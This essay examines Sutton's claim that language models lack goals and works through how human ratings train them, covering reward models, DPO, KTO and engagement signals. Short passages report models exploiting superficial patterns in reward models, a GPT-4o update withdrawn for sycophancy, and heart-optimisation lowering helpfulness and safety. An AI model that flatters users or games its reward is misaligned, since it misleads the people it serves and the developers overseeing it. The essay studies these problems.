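# Human ratings as reward for language models, and whether they supply a sense of better or worse

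## Training, reward and the claim that language models lack a sense of better or worse

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies that turn these models into chatbots train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Some judgements come from raters hired to compare answers under instructions, and others come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements and gives each answer a numerical score. The training procedure uses this score, called the reward, to make some answers more likely and others less likely.

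In September 2025 Richard Sutton said that language models have no goal, and so no "sense of better or worse". He was answering the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked him in the interview *Richard Sutton* what people who think about AI through language models are missing. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which RLHF takes its name. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, and their *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the field's standard textbook. His claim conflicts with the view, which seems natural, that a model trained with RLHF has learned that some answers are better than others.

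### The argument and the replies

Sutton did not lay his argument out in order. Put together from several passages of the conversation, it runs roughly like this:

1. One action is better than another only by reference to a goal.
2. A goal has to concern changing the world.
3. Predicting the next piece of text changes nothing in the world.
4. In ordinary use, a language model gets no feedback on what it would have been right to say.
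5. So for a language model there is no right thing to say, and no better or worse.

Premise 1 rests on a definition Sutton takes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without goals, Sutton said, you have "just a behaving system". He stated premises 2 and 3 after Patel objected that the models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Sutton did not accept this as a goal, saying, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world. Premise 4 is part of Sutton's argument for learning throughout life. He argued that a learner that improves during normal activity needs some way to tell, during that activity, what was right, and he saw none in a chatbot's conversations.

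Premises 1 to 3 rule out next-token prediction as a goal, but they show that language models have no goal at all only if next-token prediction is the sole candidate. Premise 4 gives less independent support than it appears to, because Sutton explained the lack of feedback by the lack of a goal. Anyone who doubts that the models lack a goal will want separate evidence about the feedback.

Patel also challenged the contrast between imitating and learning. He suggested that imitating human text gives a model a prior, a stock of reasonable first attempts from which it can learn by experience. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a prior belief about something, and that without a definition of the right action there is no truth for it to approximate. Patel then pointed out that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, and that models working on a mathematics problem notice a bad approach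 and start again. Sutton did not count either as prediction in the sense he cared about, because the model makes no lasting adjustment when events differ from what it predicted.

Sutton made a concession about mathematics. Patel said that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, that it resembles ordinary planning, and that a system doing it can "have a goal to find the proof". He gave part of his reasoning in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He said that researchers already know what each move does in games and mathematics, whereas a system would have to learn this in the physical world.

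Finding a proof does not change the world in any obvious way, so if it can be a goal, as Sutton concedes, premise 2 is too strong as worded. He may need only a weaker premise, that the system's own steps affect whether it reaches its goal. A rated answer seems to meet that condition, since the model composes the answer and the score depends on what it composed. But a rating lacks the independence of a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

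Neither man mentioned ratings, raters, RLHF or thumbs-up clicks in the transcript. This is odd, because RLHF was the first major application of reinforcement learning to language models, according to IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. Sutton came closest when he remarked at the start that language models are about mimicking people and "doing what people say you should do". On the Sequoia podcast, he did refer to the later stages of training, saying that people made sure the model's knowledge was correct and then froze it.

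Taking the ratings into account does not automatically refute him, since someone can know all about them and still think they supply the wrong thing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that the RLHF reward is only a proxy. It measures what looks good to humans, which is not the actual objective of solving problems correctly.

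### What the training consists of

Training starts from a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the procedure compares this forecast with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far).

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 0.51. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "Paris" more probable. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would fall to about 0.11. A language model trained only in this way, through an enormous number of such adjustments, is called a base model.

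A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to predict good replies to requests, using examples that people write or select. The calculation is the same as before, with a target token at every position, and nobody has yet judged a reply that the model composed itself.

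That happens in preference fine-tuning, which is any further training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers that people or their stand-ins judged better. In RLHF, which is one such method, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's probabilities according to the score. Many companies also train on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test for code or a proof checker. Patel had roughly this in mind when he turned to mathematics.

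Separating the stages shows an inconsistency in premise 3. Within about a minute, Sutton described the next token as an action, the thing the model should say, and then said that tokens come at the model and it has no influence on them. The second description fits the training of a base model, where the text is fixed and a guess doesn't change it. In a conversation, the token the model produces becomes part of the text, influences every token after it, and reaches a reader, so the first description fits. Premise 3 therefore fits base-model training far better than conversation, and preference fine-tuning works on conversational answers.

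### The parts of reinforcement learning

Sutton's vocabulary comes from a loop in which a learner is in a situation, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new situation, repeatedly. The learner gets a reward or a penalty "rather than instructions about what you should have done", in the words at the top of Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

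In a program that learns chess, for example, the situation is the position on the board and the action is a legal move. The policy is the rule that gives each move a probability in each position. The programmer might set the reward to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end.

Nearly every move then earns 0, which is not much to learn from. So the program also learns a value function, an estimate for each position of the reward still to come. Sutton explained to Patel how this helps. Say that the program values its position at 0.1, captures a bishop, and values the new position at 0.4. The quantity that matters is

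reward + value after − value before = 0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

The capture raises the estimated chance of winning, so the procedure reinforces it immediately, even though the game will not end for another thirty moves. This is temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques Sutton is known for. He thinks a ten-year effort to build a company works the same way. Each sign of progress raises the estimate of eventual success, and that increase rewards the step that produced it.

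In preference fine-tuning, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the answer (or each token of it), and the policy is the language model.

The theory does not specify where the reward comes from. When Patel asked about the reward function, Sutton called it "arbitrary" and gave as examples winning in chess, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and, for animals in general, avoiding pain and seeking pleasure. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) wrote that goals are "well formulated as maximizing an externally received number". Taken literally, that comes close to describing RLHF, which changes the model to raise a number it receives from outside. Sutton could not easily object that a rating is too simple to define a goal, because his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* list that complaint ("A single number? From outside the mind!?")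 among the objections to his own view.

The same slides show how Sutton could object. He treats reward as a special part of what an agent senses in its ordinary interaction with the world, whereas supervised learning "does not involve experience" and draws on special training data. A rater's score has features of both. Like a reward, it depends on what the model did. But the model receives it only in a training run that people have arranged, and it usually records what someone thought of the answer before seeing what resulted from it.

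### Patel's second thoughts

About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel restated Sutton's position more sympathetically than he had in the interview. A deployed model, he wrote, learns nothing from the computation used to run it. Even training on verifiable rewards takes place in environments that humans build, to teach skills that humans have chosen. He still objected that Sutton treats differences of degree as opposites. Imitation learning, he proposed, is "just short horizon RL" with an episode one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how good the guess was.

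The comparison between next-token training and learning from reward has a mathematical basis. A learner that samples a token and receives 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it does not has an expected reward of p, the probability it gives the correct token. The gradient of p (the direction in which to move the weights) equals p times the gradient of log p, which is the gradient that next-token training follows. For any one position, the two procedures therefore move the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. If the correct token has a probability of 0.001, the trial-and-error learner's average update is a thousandth as large, because it has to sample the right token before it learns anything, while next-token training provides that token. The episode also ends after each guess, so the guess has no effect on the next situation, which was Sutton's complaint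 in premise 3.

Patel anticipated and accepted the objection that human text records what a person was likely to say, so matching it does not give a model ground truth. But he thought imitation obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. Nobody could have trained a model to Olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch, he argued, because the model would hardly ever have produced a correct solution to reward. He compared human text to fossil fuel, a finite resource that a civilisation may need on its way to something better.

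This is a good reply to the claim that language models are a dead end. It is less clearly a reply to the claim about goals, since on this account imitation alone does not supply the truth a learner needs, and later training has to. Patel likewise described a base model that purely imitates, followed by reinforcement learning to make it "a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness", and added that this might not work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had grown more doubtful about the second step, and wrote that if a human-like learner really were close, training on verifiable outcomes would be doomed. His objection was that training in one skill after another is inefficient, which does not settle whether such training gives a model goals.

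### What "better or worse" and "goal" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from two expressions that each have several meanings. The chess program helps distinguish the meanings of "sense of better or worse".

A program learning a game has a *standard* from the start, because the scoring rule ranks outcomes before the program has learned any moves. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) give the usual formula, that the reward signal defines "the good and bad events for the agent". Sutton was denying that language models have a standard when he said that there is no definition of the right thing to say. This reading of his remark bears on premise 4 and on the conclusion. Preference fine-tuning plainly involves some ranking of outputs, but Sutton's defenders can reply that the ranking is of the wrong kind, or that it has no force once training ends and the model stops receiving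 scores.

*Evaluation* means that the program itself ranks its options and uses the ranking to choose. A value function that the program consults during play would qualify. A standard in training does not guarantee evaluation, because a program could finish a million scored games with only a table that pairs positions with moves and no estimate of how well it is doing. Sutton's word "sense" suggests evaluation, as does his remark that the models are never surprised. If premise 1 is meant to be about the system that acts and not the people who score it, this is the reading to test against it.

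None of the five steps requires *feeling*, the possibility that something is pleasant or unpleasant for the system. Sutton allows a chess program the goal of winning without suggesting that it minds losing. Feeling still enters the discussion because teachers often explain reward through pleasure and pain, as the Vanderbilt slides do, and because Sutton's examples are so often animals. Someone may hold that nothing can be better or worse for a system that feels nothing, but that would add a premise Sutton did not put forward.

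The word "goal" also needs clarifying. When Patel answered "next token prediction", he named a *training objective*, the quantity that the training procedure increases or decreases, and Premise 3 is about that objective. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander warns against assuming that a trained system's own aim is its training objective. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander was defending language models against the charge that they merely predict tokens. But by the same reasoning, if training on prediction does not make prediction the model's own aim, training on ratings does not make good ratings or good answers its aim.

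A *selected function* is the effect for which learning or evolution kept or strengthened a disposition. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but evolution kept them because they pump blood. If raters prefer answers that show their working, and training strengthens the habit of showing it, then the habit's function may be to win a higher score. This bears on premise 2 because the answer brings about the score. It is harder to say whether the score is enough of a change in the world, particularly because in RLHF it usually comes from the reward model, with no person reading the answer.

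Another kind of aim is the *aim that explains behaviour*, a goal we ascribe to a system because doing so helps us understand or predict what it does. Sutton earlier took a similar view of goals, which is awkward for his argument. In *Rich Sutton*, his notes on Sutton's essay about the definition of intelligence, Andy Matuschak reports that Sutton borrowed this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It holds that having a goal depends on how a system and an observer interact, and that we should credit a system with a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Sutton's test case was a thermostat. His argument needs the claim that language models have no goals to get from premise 1 to the conclusion. On his earlier view, this is a claim about whether ascribing goals to them helps an observer understand their behaviour, and he gave Patel no evidence about that.

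A single system can have different goals under these different uses of the word. Suppose the chess program was trained against opponents who always lost the game after losing their queen. The training objective was the expected score. Training strengthened the habit of going after the queen because it led to wins, so winning is the habit's selected function. If a stronger opponent then offers the queen as bait, an observer who assumes that the program is after queens will predict its move correctly, and one who assumes that it is playing to win will not.

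## How a rating becomes a change in the model

A chess program's reward comes from the rules of chess, but most requests to a chatbot have no such rules, so the reward has to start with somebody's judgement. Suppose someone has spilled red wine on a carpet and asks what to do. One answer is to scrub the stain with hot water, and another is to blot it with cold water. For simplicity, suppose the model gives only these two answers, scrubbing with probability 0.6 and blotting with probability 0.4.

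### What people record

Raters most often choose between two answers to the same prompt. On some interfaces, they also mark how strong their preference is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Anthropic used the eight-point scale for early versions of its model Claude. Raters can also rank a longer list. OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers for its InstructGPT models, which it presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

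A rater can also judge one answer on its own. OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the simplest judgement of this kind.

Much of this detail never reaches the model. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and stores the ratings separately. "Much better" and "slightly better" then count the same. A ranking of nine answers becomes 36 pairs. Developers can also build pairs without human raters, for instance by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one.

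Comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. Raters also do not have to decide what a 6 out of 7 means.

### From choices to scores

Say a rater reads both answers about the carpet and picks blotting. The reward model has to turn many choices like this into scores. The usual method is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, r, and that

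P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If A scores 1 more than B, they choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

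The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace its last layer, which gives a probability to each token, with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, the training procedure then reduces

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores blotting at 1 and scrubbing at 0. If the next rater picks blotting, the loss is about 0.31, and the procedure widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picks scrubbing, the loss is about 1.31, and the procedure narrows the gap by more. Each change is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the option the rater rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The changes balance when the predicted share of raters who prefer blotting matches the actual share, so if 73 raters in 100 prefer it, the best-fitting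 gap is 1.

A score gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If 95 of 100 raters reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the gap is about 2.9. If only 73 of 100 reject an answer because it recommends hot water, which will set the stain, the gap is about 1, though this mistake could ruin the carpet.

The formula also scores all the answers to a prompt on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and the reward model can only approximate them. Lambert thinks real preferences violate the assumptions behind such scores because they change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and reduce many qualities to one number. Raters also disagree or make mistakes. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Christiano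 and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random in 10% of cases.

A reward model is still useful because it can score answers that no rater has seen, at far lower cost than a human rater. But its scores are predictions of people's choices, with whatever errors come from the data and the fit.

### From scores to weights

When the language model trains on these scores, the procedure does not simply aim for the highest one. It maximises

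average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two have drifted apart. It is the average of the logarithm of π(answer)/π_ref(answer) over answers that the current model gives, and it is zero when the models are identical. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

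Increasing the average reward poses a difficulty. Words are discrete, so the procedure cannot nudge an answer slightly towards "blot" and see whether the score rises. It can, however, change the probability of each answer. The average reward is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers y, so its gradient is the sum of r(y) × ∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), this equals

the average, over answers the model itself gives, of r(y) × ∇log π(y).

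In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call this step the log-derivative trick and list it among the field's basic tools. The procedure can estimate the average by sampling answers and scoring them. It doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same method works with a reward model, a unit test or a person.

In practice the procedure first subtracts a baseline, typically the score the model can expect on that prompt:

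change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × ∇log π(answer).

In the carpet example, blotting earns 1 and scrubbing earns 0, so the expected reward at the start is 0.4. When the model suggests blotting, the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the update makes blotting more likely. When it suggests scrubbing, the multiplier is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the update makes scrubbing less likely, which also favours blotting. Subtracting the baseline makes learning much steadier. Without it, rewards of 5 and 6 would raise the probability of whichever answer the model gave, and blotting would gain only on average. The average update is the same with or without the baseline, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the baseline's contributions cancel out.

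Developers choose the baseline in different ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each step, and took the baseline from a value function like the one in the chess program. Many recent systems don't use a value function. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes sampling 32 answers to each reasoning problem and using the group's average score as the baseline. The developers subtract this average from each score and divide the result by the spread of the scores. If all 32 answers earn the same score, none is above or below average, so the scores produce no change in the model.

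An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one score for a whole answer changes the probability of every token in it. If a highly rated answer opens with "Great question!", the update makes that opening more likely too, unless other samples show that it made no difference to the score. The score only multiplies the change in the weights and never appears in the text the model reads.

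### The balance between reward and drift

The reward pulls the model towards blotting, and the penalty pulls it back towards its old habits. For any reward and any β, the two balance at

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the calculation for the carpet is:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Final probability |
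|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Blot | 0.4 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 0.83 |

The balance falls there because the objective is highest at that point. The untrained model scores 0.40, its average reward, because it has no penalty. A model that always says "blot" gets the full reward of 1, minus a penalty of about 0.46 for drifting from the untrained model, and scores 0.54. The balanced model gets a reward of 0.83, minus a penalty of 0.20, and scores about 0.63.

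A lower β gives the reward more influence. At β = 0.1 the model would recommend blotting more than 99.99% of the time, and at β = 5 it would do so only 45% of the time. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had suggested blotting just 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 0.5 would have raised this only to about 7%. A tuned model can therefore still give the lower-scoring answer most of the time, so an answer's frequency is a poor guide to its score from the reward model. An answer that starts with zero probability would stay at zero, because the formula multiplies the starting probability.

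This optimum is the target of training, but real training only approximates it. The model has far more than two possible answers, the procedure samples a tiny fraction of them, and developers stop after a limited number of steps.

### A scale without a zero

Adding 5 to both rewards, so that scrubbing earns 5 and blotting earns 6, leaves the final probabilities at 0.17 and 0.83. In the formula for the optimum, both products and Z grow by the same factor, e^10 or about 22,000, which cancels out. The updates stay the same because the baseline also rises by 5, and the reward model's loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

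Rafailov and colleagues state that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, even if the amount differs between prompts. Comparisons can therefore determine the order of the answers to a prompt and the differences between their scores, but not a zero point. Scores of 5 and 6 could belong to two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

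Developers choose by convention which score counts as zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem". For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero.

Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. If raters only compare answers to the same question, their choices do not determine whether a good answer about carpets should score higher than a bad answer about tax. Christiano and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their raters compared clips of a simulated robot or a video game that generally began in different situations, so the choices also gave some information about how one situation compared with another.

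Training on comparisons supplies a standard of better and worse among the answers to a prompt, but no standard of good and bad. A relative standard is still enough for Sutton's phrase to apply. Sutton says that a chess program has a goal, and adding 5 to its rewards for winning, drawing and losing would not change its best move either. The zero point matters when a system can affect how many rewards it collects. A robot that receives 5 extra points at every step can raise its total by continuing for as long as possible. InstructGPT could not do this in training, because each episode ended after one answer.

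### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula for the optimum to skip the reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

This expresses the reward in terms of how much more likely training has made an answer. Z would be very hard to compute for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

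loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

The procedure now needs only a fixed collection of answer pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The model doesn't write new answers during training, so none have to be scored. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

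The carpet example shows that the reward is recoverable. The probability of blotting went from 0.4 to 0.83, so β log(π/π_ref) is about 0.37. For scrubbing it is about −0.63. The difference is 1, the same as between the original rewards of 1 and 0. Each value is lower than its original reward by β log Z, which is about 0.63.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward of a tuned model, is best understood as a description of the difference between two networks. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", makes it sound like a discovery about what happens inside one network. But calculating it requires both the tuned model and the starting model, and neither has to perform the calculation when it answers a question. Almost any change to a model also has an implicit reward. For example, a model fine-tuned only on limericks is optimal for some reward that favours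 limericks. An implicit reward therefore cannot by itself show that training has given a model a goal.

DPO also complicates the view that RLHF gives models goals because RLHF is reinforcement learning. DPO resembles supervised learning, which Sutton distinguishes from learning by experience, yet in theory it aims at the same final probabilities as RLHF. In practice the results differ. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of forum posts with summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. These tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, so they do not settle which method works better today. But if the two methods did produce the same probabilities, the models would behave the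 same way, and anyone who credited only the RLHF model with a goal would have to base that on something other than its behaviour.

### What changes when the judgement is a thumbs-up

A user who clicks thumbs-up usually sees only one answer, so the click rates that answer on its own. Such ratings can therefore carry information that a comparison cannot. For example, if everyone gives both carpet answers a thumbs-down, both are probably bad. But few people click at all, and those who do follow no shared instructions.

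One way to use these reactions is to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raising the share of loved messages to 10%, and trained a network to estimate the probability of a heart. They counted every message without a heart as a "no", even if the reader had simply moved on.

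They chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, and this link was somewhat stronger than for a thumbs-up. The network's predictions were also accurate in aggregate. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

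The team then used the predicted probability as a reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety that it had trained on raters' comparisons. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the team selected among them by score and trained the model on the result with a KL penalty, rather than using the policy-gradient update. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In live tests, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised their rate by 9.7% compared with a model trained without them, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell.

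A predicted probability has a real zero, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, but most of this advantage disappears once the probability becomes a reward. Under the regularised objective, probabilities of 2% and 1% have the same effect as 92% and 91%, because only the difference between rewards matters. If a policy-gradient procedure samples two answers that nearly everyone would dislike and uses their average reward as the baseline, it will reinforce the one that people dislike slightly less.

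Another method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), keeps more of the yes or no. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed its central idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO starts from DPO's measure of how far training has raised an answer, s = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It then maximises

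- sigmoid(β(s − z₀)) for an answer that someone approved;
- sigmoid(β(z₀ − s)) for an answer that someone disapproved.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence, the average of s over the model's own answers. The procedure estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Training pushes s above z₀ for approved answers and below it for disapproved ones. If both carpet answers received a thumbs-down, KTO would lower the probability of both, leaving more for answers nobody had yet judged.

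Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that comparisons cannot supply this information. Two sets of rewards can produce the same choices and the same optimal policy, yet differ in how far the answers are above or below a fixed reference point. But KTO's own reference point measures how far the model has drifted, not satisfaction, and an answer counts as good or bad only because someone labelled it that way.

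In the researchers' tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO still did better than DPO when they kept only one answer for each prompt, which removed all comparisons and 72% of the data. However, they made the yes-or-no labels by splitting up existing comparisons, calling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. The tests therefore show that a model can learn from yes-or-no labels, but they are weaker evidence about real clicks, which come from the few users who choose to give them and may reward different things.

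### From one reward model to a mixture

The basic method is older than chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which was better, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write down.

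OpenAI applied this method to general-purpose language models with InstructGPT in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers generated by the system. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written examples and trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then used PPO to raise the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers on a further 31,000 prompts.

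Developers have since added other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals assess, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

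Current signals fall roughly into the three kinds that *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes:

| Signal | How the score arises | Where people's judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network predicts what raters or users would prefer | In the comparisons or clicks it learned from |
| AI grader | A language model assesses the answer, often against a list of criteria | In the instructions and criteria, and in the grader's own training |
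| Automatic check | A program compares the result with a known answer or runs tests | In the choice of tasks, answers and tests |

*GLM-5* describes a system that uses all three in its general training. Its developers found that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models give steady scores, but a language model can learn to exploit superficial patterns in them. AI graders resist this exploitation better, though their scores vary more. The developers also added answers written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tended to become wordy and formulaic.

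AI graders often work from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on systems that search for sources and write reports, a grader decides whether a report meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a report meets the first two, it earns 5/6, or about 0.83. *DEEPRUBRIC* combines this reward with smaller ones for following the required format, citing sources well and making enough use of search.

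Human comparisons can enter this process indirectly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people choose the better of two reports on the same question. The researchers then train a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric ranks the preferred report above the other. A grader can use these rubrics to score new reports, and those scores train another model, so people's choices affect the weights of a model that wrote neither of the reports they compared.

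Developers also combine different signals to score the same answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-Math added a reward model's score to a plain right-or-wrong check. The check is hard to fool but gives every wrong answer the same score, while the reward model can distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

Developers who combine reward signals have to choose how to weight them, because comparisons about helpfulness and safety don't determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Adding 5 to one signal still changes nothing, but multiplying it by 5 changes how large a loss in the other signals a gain in that signal can offset. Han and colleagues at Meta chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 themselves, and OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. The standard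 in preference fine-tuning therefore comes partly from the people who gave the ratings and partly from the developers who set the weights.

The mixture also makes Sutton's claim harder to apply to a whole model. *GLM-5* describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science and code, which come close to the case where he accepted that a system could have a goal. The same model also received rewards for sounding empathetic and natural, where success can only be measured by how a person or trained grader rates the answer.

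## What ratings measure, and when the higher-rated answer is worse

A high score for empathy does not show what the rater was judging. A rater who prefers one answer may be applying the company's rules, reporting what she believes to be true, or choosing what she would like to read. A rating can be wrong only by a standard other than the rating itself, and that standard depends on what the rater was asked to do.

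### Whose judgement a rating carries

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgement, give evidence about something, or decide the matter on their own authority.

In an invented case, a woman plans to spend her savings on opening a candle shop and asks a chatbot what it thinks. One answer warns that her sales forecast looks far too high. The other praises her courage and encourages her to go ahead. Six of ten raters prefer the encouraging answer, and four prefer the warning.

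If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, each should choose the answer the designers would have chosen if they had time to read every one. If the company's guidelines put candour first, the six raters who chose the encouraging answer made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them just because they disagree. The split between raters is noise or a sign of unclear instructions. If the designers later favoured encouragement, the same six ratings would become correct.

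If raters give evidence, the designers have a reason to listen even when they disagree. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether the forecast is realistic, the four raters may be right and the six wrong, and the judgment of one accountant who knows the candle trade may be better evidence than all ten ratings. If the evidence is about what people want to read, the split gives an estimate that about 60% of people prefer encouragement. A rater can hardly be mistaken about her own preference, but ten raters can give a poor estimate of everyone else's.

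If raters have authority, they settle the question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random to represent the public. Under majority rule the encouraging answer wins, and no answer was correct independently of the vote. A rater could still misread the question, and the procedure could be unfair, for instance by leaving out people who had lost money in a failed business. But if designers overrule the vote because they dislike the result, they take back the authority they gave the raters.

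Coyne finds all three roles for raters in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Coyne classes this as seeking evidence. Some combinations of these roles are incoherent. For example, a company cannot remove raters for disagreeing with it and then claim that the rest speak for the public. Coyne worries that a company could use such a claim to pass on responsibility for model behaviour it still controls.

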